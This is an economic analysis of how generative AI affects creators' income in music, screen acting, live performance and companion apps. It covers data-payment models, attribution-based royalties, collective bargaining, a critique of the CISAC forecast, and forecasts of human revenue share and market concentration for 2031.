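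In the model, two creators sell work on a platform, and one is better than the other. Each has her own style, and customers will pay less for work that is far from their own taste. The platform also sells AI work, which suits every customer's taste exactly if the software has trained on both creators. The platform sets one price for all human work and another for AI work, and pays creators 30 per cent of the revenue from their own sales. A creator who leaves takes her training data with her.

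The table scales up one of the paper's numerical examples to 1,000 customers and converts its prices into dollars.

| | Before AI | AI, data unpaid | AI, data paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of human work | $2.75 | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of AI work | – | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Better creator's customers | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Weaker creator's customers | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| AI's customers | – | 602 | 925 |
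| Better creator's income | $351 | $367 | $904 |
| Weaker creator's income | $103 | $52 | $763 |
| Platform's income | $1,059 | $4,289 | $3,889 |

When the data is unpaid, the platform keeps all the AI revenue, so it wants to push customers towards AI by raising the price of human work. But the weaker creator must earn $52 from her own sales to cover the cost of staying on the platform, and she just breaks even at a price of $3.51. If the price went any higher, she would leave, and without her data the AI would become worse and harder to prompt. The platform therefore stops at $3.51, which leaves her with 49 customers.

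If the law also requires the platform to pay creators 30 per cent of its AI revenue, divided equally, the weaker creator's half comes to $763. She will then stay even if nobody buys her work, so the platform no longer has any reason to protect her sales. It raises the price of human work to $6.25, but none of her customers would pay more than $4. All her customers leave, and so do most of the better creator's, although the AI's quality and price have not changed.

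Paying for data makes both creators much better off but leaves customers worse off. In the unpaid case, people who buy human work pay $621 less in total than they would have been willing to, compared with $28 less in the paid case. The platform also loses $400, so it would not choose to pay for data in this example, although it would if creators' costs were high enough.

The human share gives a different picture from the customer counts. It is 30 per cent before AI, 9 per cent when the data is unpaid, and 30 per cent again when the data is paid. This result is good for creators' incomes but bad for anyone who wants people to keep listening to human singers. If the AI becomes $1.50 better by itself, it takes all 1,000 customers, and each creator earns $1,050 even though nobody buys their work.

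Much of this may not apply to music. In the unpaid case, the weaker creator is protected only because the platform cannot do without her, whereas a music generator trained on a hundred thousand singers can do without almost any one of them. A singer it dropped would lose her customers whether or not the law required payment, so being paid could only help her. In the economic model, creators who leave also take their data with them, as when a licence expires, but a singer cannot easily remove her influence from a generator that has already trained on her records. Finally, a streaming service does not set a price for each song, though it could get a similar effect by recommending human singers to fewer people once their royalties no longer depended on being heard.

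A singer also has more to lose than this year's sales, because if nobody has heard her for five years, she has no fans to return to when her data licence comes up for renewal. Zhang and colleagues include this effect in their model. A platform that cares only about profit pays each musician a fixed fee, just large enough to match what she could earn without the licence. As AI music takes over her market, she could earn less elsewhere, so the fee falls. In Luo and colleagues' model, creators gain from better AI because the law entitles them to a share of revenue. Without that entitlement, better AI could reduce what creators earn from their data while increasing the platform's profits.

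### Royalties according to contribution

An equal split is crude because it pays singers the same whether the software learned a great deal from their records or almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues propose paying each musician a fixed fee plus a royalty that depends on an attribution score, a statistical estimate of how much her whole catalogue contributed to the music the AI produces.

The difficulty is that the scores are noisy, and musicians with rent to pay dislike an income that jumps about at random. The proposed royalty rate is therefore

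royalty rate = informativeness ÷ risk aversion,

with a maximum of 100 per cent. Informativeness measures how much a musician's true contribution rises, on average, when her score rises by one unit. It is 1 when the score is as good as the truth and 0 when it is useless. If the real variation in a musician's contribution is as large as the noise, informativeness is 0.5. If the noise is nine times as large, it is 0.1, and nearly all her pay should come as a fixed fee. This formula is for a platform or a regulator that wants pay to follow contribution, because a platform interested only in profit would offer no royalty at all.

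To test current attribution scores, Zhang and colleagues trained a music generator on 22 musicians' catalogues, then measured what happened when they left one catalogue out. Liang and Lu's proposed copyright rule would need the same computationally intensive test. Zhang and colleagues compared the results with two attribution methods that need less computation. For six of the 22 musicians under one method, and three under the other, a higher score went with a lower real contribution. Even when the methods ranked musicians in a similar order, their scores could differ by orders of magnitude, which makes them no use for setting payments. For nearly all the musicians, a fixed fee was the better contract. A second experiment, with written melodies from 100 catalogues, led to the same conclusion.

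Better measurement would not solve everything, because musicians resemble one another. An AI company might be willing to pay $100 for the recordings of either of two similar singers, but only $110 for both. Once it has one singer's recordings, the other's are worth $10 to it. If it bargains with the singers separately, it can tell each one that it already has the other's recordings, and get both catalogues for $20 in total.

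Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Market Design for AI* that strong copyright would fail creators even if negotiations cost nothing, because each creator who sells is also selling part of what the others have to offer. A powerful buyer pushes the price down further. Although nobody else can supply what unusual creators have, in the model they do worse than the rest, compared with what would be best for society, because the AI company prefers representative data.

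Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all the creators together and divides the proceeds. In the example, it could refuse to sell either catalogue for less than $110 and give each singer $55. Collecting societies such as GEMA already do something similar with songwriters' royalties. The proposal assumes that the intermediary knows everything it needs to and always acts in creators' interests, which most musicians would not say of their own collecting society.

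Collective bargaining can make the pool larger, but someone still has to divide it among many people. In Luo and colleagues' example, the creators' part of AI revenue is $1,526. If the weaker creator had supplied 1 per cent of what the AI learned, payment by contribution would give her $15 of a pool that size, which would not cover her $52 of costs, so she would leave. In their extended model, too, payment by contribution may not keep creators whose data adds little, whereas an equal split does.

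The figures for music are just as discouraging. If Suno had to give musicians 30 per cent of its $300 million, they would receive $90 million, about 0.8 per cent of what Spotify paid out in 2025. If that money were divided in proportion to Spotify royalties, an artist who earns $10 million there would get $82,000 and one who earns $10,000 would get $82, before any label took its cut. An equal split among Spotify's 13 million uploaders would give them $7 each.

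Still, $82 may be enough. AI music takes about 0.3 per cent of Spotify's royalties, which costs the artist on $10,000 a year about $30, so the payment would more than cover her loss. If AI music took 10 per cent, she would lose about $1,000, and Suno's revenue would have to be about twelve times as large for the same 30 per cent share to cover it.

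## How concentrated could these markets become, and what share could people keep?

How much of a market's income people keep depends on how much of the spending goes to synthetic performers, and on how much of that money still reaches people:

human share = *a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *r*.

Here *a* is the fraction of a market's spending that goes on human performers, and *h* is the fraction of that money that reaches them. The rest is spent on synthetic performers, and *r* is the fraction of it that reaches human performers, for example as a fee for the use of their voice. The table shows the human share when *h* is 0.30.

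| *a* | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Each $100 that moves from human to synthetic performers costs people $25 in the middle column and nothing in the last one. When *r* equals *h*, human performers as a group earn the same whether audiences choose them or synthetic performers, although the singer who loses a listener may not be the one who gets the licence fee.

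These values are roughly right for recorded music. Streaming services pass on 65 to 70 per cent of their revenue, as Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero note, and *h* cannot exceed that share. In the earlier example, a signed singer received $13 of every $100 and an independent one $60. If two-thirds of spending goes to signed singers, the average share is about 0.29. An *r* of 0.05 is close to what singers would get if a music generator paid labels 30 per cent of its revenue and the labels passed on a fifth of that. An *r* of 0.30 requires something like the voice licences that give the singer half the royalties.

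Human performers can lose market share without losing income if the market grows. Worldwide revenue from recorded music grew by 6.4 per cent in 2025, to $31.7 billion (Szczepanski, 2026, *Global Music Report 2026*). The RIAA (2026), the record companies' trade association, reports that American revenue grew by 6.9 per cent in the first half of 2026. Five more years of growth at 6.4 per cent would make the worldwide market 36 per cent larger, so the human share could fall from 0.29 to 0.21 before performers as a group received fewer dollars. With inflation, their purchasing power would fall before the share reached 0.21.

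The formula treats *a* and *r* as separate, but a law that raises *r* can lower *a*. In the numerical example from Luo and colleagues, human work's share of spending, *a*, is about 0.30 when the platform pays nothing for training data. When the platform must share its AI revenue, *r* rises from 0 to 0.30 and *a* falls to about 0.08. Further improvements in AI lower *a* only when the platform must share revenue, because a platform that doesn't pay for data still has to protect human sales.

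A fall in *a* can also lower *r*. In the model from Zhang and colleagues, a musician's licence fee falls as AI music takes over her market.

Political pressure points towards a higher *r*. Woodbridge and O'Hare report that about 10,000 people and organisations answered a British government consultation on copyright through its online portal, and that 88 per cent wanted to require AI companies to get a licence in every case. Only 3 per cent supported the government's preferred rule, which would have let companies use work unless its owner opted out. People who answer such consultations usually have a stake in the result, so the responses show how strongly creators feel rather than what voters want.

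### The forecast that a quarter of creators' income is at risk

The most widely quoted forecast in this area comes from CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators. Its *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) estimates that 24 per cent of music creators' revenue and 21 per cent of audiovisual creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028. Deezer, which took part in the research, rounds the music figure to "nearly 25%".

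CISAC commissioned the *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI in Music, and Audiovisual* (2024) from the consulting firm PMP Strategy. The study first projects what the societies would collect for music in 2028 without AI, mostly by extending past growth. It then multiplies each kind of income by an estimated loss rate.

| Source of royalties | 2028 without AI | Loss rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
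| Digital | €6.9 billion | 30% | €2.1 billion |
| Television and radio | €3.5 billion | 22% | €0.8 billion |
| Live and background music | €4.2 billion | 21% | €0.9 billion |
| CDs and video | €0.4 billion | 21% | €0.1 billion |
| Other | €0.7 billion | 0% | – |
| Total | €15.8 billion | 24% | €3.8 billion |

(The columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The projections without AI are reasonable, but the loss rates are informed guesses based on about 50 interviews in the summer of 2024 and on workshops with authors' societies, which want governments to make AI companies pay. PMP Strategy had no data on how much AI music people played, and acknowledged that nobody had yet measured its effect on streaming.

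The forecast also covers different people from those in the human share. It counts songwriters' and composers' royalties, not singers' pay, and leaves out voice cloning because that mainly concerns performers' rights. It assumes that humans will keep performing concerts, since audiences want a musician they can identify with. It contributes only an estimate of *a* to a forecast of performers' income.

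The study measures creators' losses against a larger income projected for 2028, although CISAC's announcement says they could lose a large share of "their current income". Subtracting the €3.8 billion loss from the projected €15.8 billion leaves €12 billion, slightly more than the €11.8 billion that the societies collected in 2023. Songwriters' income would stay almost flat for five years rather than fall by a quarter, though inflation would make them poorer.

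So far, AI music has taken much less of the market than PMP Strategy expected in its study. It put AI music's share of streaming revenue at about 5 per cent in 2025 and 18 per cent in 2028, plus 3 per cent from new services built around AI. In early 2026, AI music's measured share of Spotify's royalties was about 0.3 per cent. That share would have to grow almost sixfold every year to reach 18 per cent by the middle of 2028. If it doubled every year, it would reach about 1.5 per cent by then.

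Songwriters' royalties show no obvious damage either. *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* (Schlinger, 2026) reports that authors' societies collected €6.57 billion from digital music in 2025. That total includes the American Mechanical Licensing Collective, a new CISAC member that accounts for about 52 per cent of the growth in all collections, or roughly €0.8 billion. Even if all of that was digital, the other societies collected about €5.75 billion, compared with about €5.3 billion on the study's path without AI. Royalties might have grown faster without AI music, but the totals show no sign of the loss the study projected by 2025, about a twelfth of songwriters' streaming income.

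The error seems to come mainly from a business decision. PMP Strategy's interviewees expected streaming services to fill mood playlists with AI tracks to save on royalties. Instead, Deezer had removed more than 42 million AI tracks from its recommendations by August 2026, and Spotify now restricts invented artists too. The services could change their minds, so the forecast may still come true.

The study's forecast was more accurate for companies that sell music generators. It expected four consumer services to have 60 million users each in 2028, with a tenth of users paying €60 a year. That would bring each service €360 million a year. Suno's annual revenue had already reached $300 million by 2026.

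### Ranges for 2031

The ranges below are judgements. Each market has a single value of *h*, so the width of its range reflects only uncertainty about synthetic performers. The last column gives the chance that the human share falls within the range if that value of *h* is right.

| Market | *a* | *h* | *r* | Human share in 2031 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded music | 0.85–0.98 | 0.30 | 0.02–0.15 | 0.26–0.30 | 75% |
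| Live performance | 0.93–0.99 | 0.40 | 0.10–0.30 | 0.38–0.40 | 85% |
| Screen acting | 0.70–0.95 | 0.10 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.07–0.10 | 60% |
| Companion apps | 0 | – | 0–0.05 | 0–0.05 | 90% |
| Companion apps and subscriptions to real people | 0.40–0.80 | 0.80 | 0–0.05 | 0.32–0.65 | 50% |

**Recorded music.** An *a* of 0.85 would mean that AI music's share of listening revenue had slightly more than doubled every year since early 2026. That is possible, since AI acts already release about one in ten new hits, though their hits may be smaller and some of their plays may be fake. The upper end assumes that services keep AI music out of most recommendations. Synthetic music already has a little over 1 per cent of total spending on music if Suno subscriptions are counted.

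Contracts could easily affect the human share more than AI does. If *h* rose to 0.35 because more singers released their own records, the human share would be 0.30 even at the low end of the range.

The lower limit for *a* should drop to about 0.70 if AI music earns more than 1 per cent of Spotify's royalties in the first half of 2027, or if a large service begins recommending songs by performers it owns. Another rise in uploads would not justify this change. Almost 40 per cent of the music released worldwide in July 2026 used AI, according to Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026), but uploads have so far been a poor guide to listening. For *r*, the most useful evidence would be a label's accounts showing how much of its income from Suno or Udio reached singers.

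**Live performance.** The *h* of 0.40 is an assumption, because what a performer keeps varies widely between a stadium tour and a night in a bar. The evidence for a high *a* is better. The ABBA avatars draw large crowds, but the show needed a world-famous group whose members were willing to license their likenesses. Other acts of that kind could also demand a good share of the money, so *r* is higher here than in recorded music. Schlinger reports that authors' societies' income from live and background music grew by 7.7 per cent in 2025 and overtook their income from television and radio.

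The forecast for *a* would fall if an invented singer with AI-written songs filled arenas in several countries, especially if the tour still sold well in its second year, after the novelty had worn off. It would also fall if equipment let avatar shows play ordinary venues cheaply.

**Screen acting.** A producer may hire a human lead and generate the crowd, so *a* must count each film or programme in proportion to its human and synthetic parts. The *h* of 0.10 is again an assumption. PMP Strategy expects entirely AI-generated work to earn 4 per cent of television revenue in 2028, 2 per cent of subscription video revenue, 8 per cent on advertising-funded services such as YouTube, and 13 per cent on social media. These forecasts exclude synthetic extras in otherwise human films. They also date from 2024, when one of the study's interviewees thought a high-quality AI-generated two-hour film was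 out of reach. The range for people's share in 2031 therefore extends much lower than the forecasts imply.

The social media figure overstates the threat to actors because most people in short videos never earned an actor's wage. The strongest evidence for a lower *a* would be two feature films with synthetic leads that made a profit from ticket sales, the second with less publicity than the first. A union contract that set a minimum fee for using an invented performer would raise *r*.

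**Companionship.** The human share depends almost entirely on how the market is defined. In companion apps alone, *a* is zero and people receive only *r*, which is close to nothing unless a celebrity has licensed her voice. OnlyFans users spent about $7.84 billion on human creators, who kept roughly 80 per cent. If OnlyFans and companion apps form one market, and the apps earned $120 million in 2025, *a* is 0.98 and the human share is 0.79. Adding The Economist's figure of $2.5 billion for AI-generated adult content lowers *a* to 0.75 and the human share to 0.60.

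The low end of the wider range would follow if spending on synthetic companions and adult content grew by a little under 30 per cent a year while OnlyFans stayed flat. The best single indicator is OnlyFans' revenue. If it fell for two years while synthetic rivals grew, that would suggest customers treat OnlyFans and its rivals as substitutes, and *a* could then fall below 0.40. If companion apps began paying well-known people well for faithful replicas and kept those customers for years, *r* could pass 0.05.

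### Personas and owners

The human share does not show how many performers divide the money. Computer games are one market with far more products than anyone can try. Steam, an online shop for games, added 268 titles in 2010 and about 20,000 in 2025. *The AI Wave and the Reinvention of Game Discovery* (Madanamootoo, 2026) calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.96 for the hours people spent on 5,155 of its games. The most popular 1 per cent of the games had 73.5 per cent of the hours, and the top 10 per cent had 94.8 per cent. These two shares imply a Pareto exponent of about 1.1 at the top, which means that playing time is slightly more concentrated than earnings among Spotify's highest-earning artists, where the exponent is 1.28.

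The data cover only 12,393 players and date from the mid-2010s, so AI had nothing to do with the result. A small sample can also exaggerate inequality, because it may happen to include several players of an obscure game or none. Madanamootoo regards 0.96 as a minimum for today because later statistics all suggest further concentration. But one of those statistics, the share of new games with fewer than ten reviews, shows no clear trend. It was 49.8 per cent in 2023, 43.6 per cent in 2024 and 48.9 per cent in 2025.

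The same players' purchases were spread much more evenly across games than their playing time, with a Gini coefficient of only 0.78, partly because a player can spend thousands of hours on a favourite game but buys it only once. A market that pays performers for each hour people spend watching or listening, as music streaming roughly does, will therefore tend to be more unequal than one that pays per sale, even if audiences have the same tastes.

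Madanamootoo also simulated how a year's 20,000 new games would share a fixed pool of money. The median game received $246 when the pool was divided by popularity, and $1,417 when 5 per cent of it was split equally among the less popular half. Under a rule that gave weight to the number of players and capped each game's payment, the median was $2,855. The exact amounts depend on the assumptions, but the changes in payment rules raised the median without any player changing games.

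The market for synthetic performers could easily become less concentrated by persona while becoming more concentrated by owner, or the reverse. These are separate forecasts for 2031, with the chance of each in brackets.

| Market | Persona-level | Owner-level |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded music | The top 1,500 artists take 40–50% of Spotify's royalties (70%) | The five largest owners take 20–60% of synthetic music revenue (50%) |
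| Live performance | No invented persona has one of the year's 20 highest-earning tours (90%) | The five largest owners take over 70% of spending on synthetic shows (75%) |
| Screen acting | No invented persona has led three films that each took $100 million (85%) | The five largest owners take 40–80% of revenue from invented actors (50%) |
| Companion apps | No single character has more than 5% of users' time (75%) | The five largest firms take 60–90% of revenue (65%) |

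In recorded music, the top 1,500 artists received about half of Spotify's royalties in 2025, and lower-ranked artists had been slowly catching up. Synthetic music dilutes everyone's royalties, but no AI act appears to have earned enough yet to join the top 1,500.

The range for concentration among owners is wide in music because anyone with a generator can enter the market, but a streaming service or major label could do so with an advantage nobody else has. If a service gave its own performers a fifth of its playlists, it might become the largest owner within a month. A synthetic arena show or feature film needs far more money than a song, so fewer firms can own one.

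The forecast for companion apps has better support, because the top tenth of apps already earn 89 per cent of the revenue and no single character is far ahead of the rest. A law that let users take their conversation history to a rival would lower the forecast for concentration among owners. A ruling that gave owners rights over a persona's voice and style would raise concentration among personas in all four markets, because it would remove the near-copies that compete with the leading persona.

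### Are mid-career performers the most exposed?

The Economist expected mid-ranking artists to lose most from AI, and the loss of mid-paid jobs after television arrived supports that view. Spotify's figures are evidence against it, because the lower ranks gained on the stars between 2017 and 2025. But most of that period came before AI music, and figures for ranks don't track individual artists.

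Mid-career and mid-ranking are also different. Two singers may both be 45 and earn $60,000 a year. One gets 80 per cent of her income from concerts and records under her own name and the rest from anonymous work, such as jingles and background vocals. For the other, the proportions are reversed. Suppose AI takes 60 per cent of the anonymous work and 5 per cent of the named work. The first singer loses 16 per cent of her income and the second loses 49 per cent. PMP Strategy expects AI to take about 60 per cent of music libraries' revenue by 2028, so the figure for anonymous work is plausible, though PMP's music forecasts have been too high so far.

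The best argument that working musicians would be hurt more than stars or hobbyists is that their costs take up most of their revenue. A musician who takes in $50,000 and spends $40,000 on travel, equipment and a band lives on $10,000. If her revenue falls by 10 per cent and her costs stay the same, she loses half her income. A star has a much larger margin, and a hobbyist never depended on the money.

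Beginners may lose more jobs, because small parts and cheap commissions are the easiest to replace. Those jobs are also where people learn and meet employers. Björn Ulvaeus, CISAC's president and a member of ABBA, thinks starting and sustaining a creative career is already much harder than when he began, according to Schlinger. But a beginner has less income to lose and can change profession more easily than someone who has spent 20 years becoming a good session singer.

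A performer's exposure therefore depends less on her age or rank than on how much of her income comes from customers who do not care who she is. Mid-career performers probably stand to lose the most money per person (a chance of perhaps 60 per cent), and beginners the largest share of jobs. Researchers could test both claims with tax or union records that follow the same performers for several years and separate named from anonymous work. If performers with a following lost as much as anonymous ones of the same age and income, the human premium would be weaker than assumed in the forecasts for music and live performance.
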